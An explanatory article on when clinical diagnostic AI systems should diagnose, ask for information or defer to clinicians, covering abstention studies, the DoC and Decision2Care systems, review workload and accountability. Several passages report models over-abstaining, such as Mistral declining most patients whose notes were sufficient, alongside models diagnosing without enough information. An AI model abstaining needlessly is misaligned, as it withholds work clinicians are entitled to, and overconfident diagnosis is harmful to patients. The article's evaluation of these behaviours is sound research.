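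| Model | Diagnosed despite too little information | Abstained despite enough information | Correct disease category when it diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% | 60.0% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24.0% | 58.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69.0% | 20.7% | 47.7% |
| Med42-8B (a medical model) | 91.6% | 4.8% | 40.5% |

Mistral looks the most careful because it abstained on most patients, whether or not their notes contained enough information. About 9% of the notes contained too little. Among 1,000 patients with that share of incomplete notes, GPT-5.4 would abstain on 159, of whom 27 (17%) had incomplete notes. Mistral would abstain on 599, of whom 68 (11%) did. Choosing patients at random would give 9%, so Mistral's abstentions are almost no help in identifying incomplete notes.

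More reasoning didn't stop Gemini 2.5 Flash from diagnosing patients who had too little information. It diagnosed 24.2% of them with reasoning switched off, 18.9% with a short reasoning budget and 23.2% with a longer one, and it abstained on about 71% of the patients who had enough information.

Presacan and colleagues also revealed the notes one section at a time, starting with the symptoms. When the instructions didn't mention asking for more information, GPT-5.4 asked in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists would have waited, and Gemini in fewer than a tenth. The models asked so rarely partly because the instructions told them to provide a diagnosis. Their early diagnoses were less accurate than those made once there was enough information. When the instructions encouraged asking, the models made fewer early diagnoses, but they also never gave a diagnosis for many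 patients whose notes were sufficient.

Few of the notes were insufficient, so the first column of the table is less certain than the second. The researchers also picked notes by length to ensure they had enough content, so ordinary notes probably lack information more often than these did.

Training may work better than instructions. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on hospital notes annotated with the diagnostic criteria that each patient met. About half the notes lacked the evidence for a firm diagnosis. Before training, the best model recognised such uncertainty with 5.7% accuracy, and afterwards the four scored between 59% and 66%. They averaged 47% on diseases absent from the training notes. Recognising uncertainty mattered even more for those diseases, because the models named the right one in only 26% to 29% of cases.

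### Asking or handing over

Abstention can mean that a patient needs one more question or needs a doctor, and the difference matters in a clinic. Yang and Wu tested these as separate choices. They showed models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each of 50 synthetic patient records, without telling them how much was missing, which gave 200 test situations. The model could diagnose from a list of diseases, ask for more information, or defer. If it asked, it chose one of the unanswered questions, received the answer from the record, and then had to diagnose or defer.

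| Model | Diagnosed at once | Asked | Deferred at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. For the same patients, Gemini deferred immediately 3 times and GPT 51 times. Some of this difference may be because GPT ran with its reasoning turned off.

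The researchers also tested whether Qwen asked good questions. In the 105 situations where it asked one and there was something left to learn, they compared its question with one picked at random. After its own question, Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time, and 64.8% of those diagnoses were right. After the random question, it gave a diagnosis 57.1% of the time, and 66.7% of those were right. Its own questions may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, but there is no sign that they made its diagnoses more reliable.

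They then ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two options, diagnose or abstain:

| Outcome | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked when nothing was left to reveal | – | 25 |

The option to ask reduced correct diagnoses by 27 and wrong ones by two. With complete records, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2, but mainly because Qwen kept asking in half of those situations instead of reaching a diagnosis. With incomplete records, they rose from 23 to 28, which could easily be due to chance. The limit of one question per patient may partly explain these results, since a doctor who learns little from one question can ask another. The patients' records also don't show which action was right, so the test can't measure whether a deferral was sensible or needless.

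### Committing during a consultation

A system that listens to a consultation doesn't need to ask questions, because the clinician is already asking them. It only has to decide when it has heard enough to diagnose the patient. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small language model to make this decision. After every two utterances, the model either names a diagnosis or waits.

Training the system was difficult because records of past consultations include the final diagnosis but not when it became clear. The researchers estimated that moment by having another model predict the diagnosis eight times at each point in the conversation. They chose the earliest point after the opening exchanges from which at least six of the eight predictions were correct at every point until the end. The system learned to wait before that point and give the diagnosis after it.

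They then refined it with rewards. A correct first diagnosis earned 1, a wrong one −4.5, and never giving one −1.5. On these numbers alone, a diagnosis with probability $p$ of being right is better than permanent silence when

$$p - 4.5(1-p) > -1.5, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 54.5\%$$

This is Chow's rule in another form. Further rewards favoured earlier correct diagnoses and penalised later predictions that were wrong.

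The test used 60 transcripts of simulated ambulance calls and 69 of doctors practising history-taking:

| System | Ambulance calls: first diagnosis correct | Ambulance calls: predictions wrong from then on | History-taking: first diagnosis correct | History-taking: predictions wrong from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 76.7% | 16.4% | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 17.9% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
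| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 18.1% | 48.8% | 53.9% |

DoC did well to come this close, given that it is much smaller. But in the history-taking conversations, every system's first diagnosis was wrong about half the time, too often for a busy doctor to want the interruption.

One clinician with emergency medical training also worked through the ambulance transcripts. After 30% of the conversation, DoC was right in 70.0% of cases and the clinician in 61.7%. After the whole conversation, DoC was right in 80.0% and the clinician in 90.0%. Each gap is only five or six transcripts, and only one clinician took part, but the results suggest a system could be useful for early suggestions and still do worse than the clinician on the final diagnosis. The same clinician, who could by then see the right answers, rated DoC's behaviour helpful in 35 cases, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20.

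### Decision2Care and the cost of review

Decision2Care, from November 2026, gives the clearest figures on how a confidence threshold affects workload. At each step, such as choosing the next test, its model assigns a probability to every option on a menu, and a simple program carries out the most probable one. The model never writes text. It reaches a diagnosis by working down the standard catalogue of disease codes, from broad chapters to single diseases, so it can choose from far more diagnoses than an ordinary classifier.

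Bao and colleagues tested it on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, all with one of 12 diseases. They set a confidence threshold of 70% so that the system would keep about half the cases:

| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the system | 265 | 4 | 269 |
| Sent to a clinician | 210 | 67 | 277 |
| Total | 475 | 71 | 546 |

The threshold flagged 67 of the 71 wrong diagnoses (94%) and 210 of the 475 correct ones, so a clinician would review about four cases for each error found. Reviewing 277 cases at random would have found about 36 errors, so using the confidence score nearly doubled the number found. Reviewing the other 269 cases would find only four more errors, at about 67 reviews each. Checking everyone would be worthwhile for a hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis worse than 67 reviews.

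In another part of the study, intensive-care clinicians took a median of 3.4 minutes to predict from a patient's records whether the patient would die. If an independent diagnosis took as long, the 277 reviews would take about 16 hours.

The reduction in patients needing review depends heavily on appendicitis. The system kept 130 of the 148 patients with appendicitis and was right about all 130. It kept only 139 (35%) of the other 398 patients and was right about 97% of those 139. A hospital where appendicitis is less common would have to review a larger share of its patients.

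The confidence score fell when evidence was missing. When the researchers removed the patients' histories, the system kept 35% of cases instead of 50% and was still right on 97.5% of those. When they replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, it kept only 4%. Most of the models in Safe-Psych handled missing evidence less well, although the tasks differ a lot. The study didn't include patients with a disease outside the 12, so it can't show whether confidence would also fall for an unfamiliar condition.

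The system misdiagnosed four cases that it did not defer. All four involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and in each, a single imaging report pushed the system's confidence above the threshold. One patient had pancreatitis, but the system diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder after the ultrasound report described findings compatible with one. Bao and colleagues argue that a clinician would have weighed the report against the history, examination and blood tests. If so, a clinician could have helped most with cases that the system did not defer.

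### When a clinician would still do better

The 67 flagged errors are only opportunities for correction. Decision2Care was right about 75.8% of the patients it flagged. If clinicians diagnosed those patients independently and were right with probability $q$, the accuracy of the whole arrangement would be

$$\frac{265 + 277q}{546}$$

With $q$ at 90%, accuracy rises from 87.0% to 94.2%. With $q$ at 70%, the 277 reviews the hospital paid for lower accuracy to 84.0%.

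It is unclear whether clinicians' accuracy is above or below the threshold. In an earlier study, four physicians worked up 290 admissions from the benchmark that supplied most of these cases and diagnosed 77.6% correctly. That figure includes easy patients, so they might do worse on the flagged ones. However, they worked from records, while the treating doctors, whose recorded diagnoses served as the right answers, had seen the patients.

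Some clinicians will check the system's diagnosis instead of starting afresh. The flagged group has about three times as many right diagnoses as wrong ones, so this review helps only if the clinician's rate of overturning right diagnoses is less than a third of their rate of correcting wrong ones. If the clinician corrected half of the errors, about 12 more patients would end up with the right diagnosis if a tenth of the right diagnoses were overturned, but about 8 fewer would if a fifth were.

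Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of physicians who discuss a case and choose the next question or test. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that, in a study published in *Science* in October, the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Bao and colleagues add that it also outperformed them on emergency department records. Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) gives earlier results on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, of which the system solved up to 85.5% and 21 physicians solved an average of 20%. If those earlier figures held in practice, handing such a case to a generalist would help only when the system's chance of being right was below about 20%.

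The results Microsoft reported for its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator probably don't hold in practice. When Microsoft announced the system in 2025, it said the physicians in the comparison had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, which doctors would normally use for a puzzling patient. The test cases were also difficult journal cases with known diagnoses, so they can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in a patient with a common one. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system chose tests with a lower estimated cost, but this was also in a controlled simulation, where tests never cause complications or delays.

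Even so, the result weakens the case for sending every doubtful patient to whichever doctor is available. Deferral should still improve the diagnosis when the clinician can learn something the system can't. Ge and colleagues note that ambulance crews don't always say aloud what they see, such as a patient's skin colour, so a system that reads only the transcript will miss it. Deferral should also help when the case goes to a specialist in the suspected disease, who may be far more accurate than a generalist.

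Deferring to a clinician helps much less when the clinician and the system work from the same record and find the same patients difficult. Bao and colleagues asked three intensive-care clinicians to predict deaths in 72 cases that over-represented the system's mistakes. In 20 of the 33 cases where the system's 90-day prediction was wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too.

### Who answers for the decision

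Accountability is another reason to involve a clinician, besides accuracy. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases, but argue that the doctor's lasting role is to accept the risk of acting under uncertainty and answer for the result. Choosing a treatment involves deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and the best choice may depart from the guidelines because of the patient's other illnesses, circumstances or goals. A person has to answer for that departure because software bears no consequences if the treatment goes badly.

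This is mainly an argument about treatment, so a hospital could accept it and still defer fewer diagnoses. The system would name the disease, and the doctor would decide with the patient what to do about it. But Parsons and Rodman add that ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A doctor who signs off 269 diagnoses without looking at them doesn't meet that condition, even if 265 are right. On their view, a confidence threshold can determine how closely a doctor examines each case, but the doctor must still think about every one.

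The drawback of that position grows as the systems improve. If independent review makes diagnoses less accurate, patients suffer extra errors for the sake of accountability. Parsons and Rodman reply, in effect, that a clinician who will answer for the outcome weighs the options differently. That is plausible, but the resulting decision isn't always better, since a doctor who fears blame may order unnecessary tests.

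Accountability can also be shared, rather than resting on one doctor's review. Bao and colleagues cite an American Medical Association proposal to divide responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. The hospital's share would naturally include setting the threshold. Setting it at 70% means accepting that about 1.5% of unchecked diagnoses will be wrong, and the people who choose it could answer for that decision as a doctor would for deciding against a further test.
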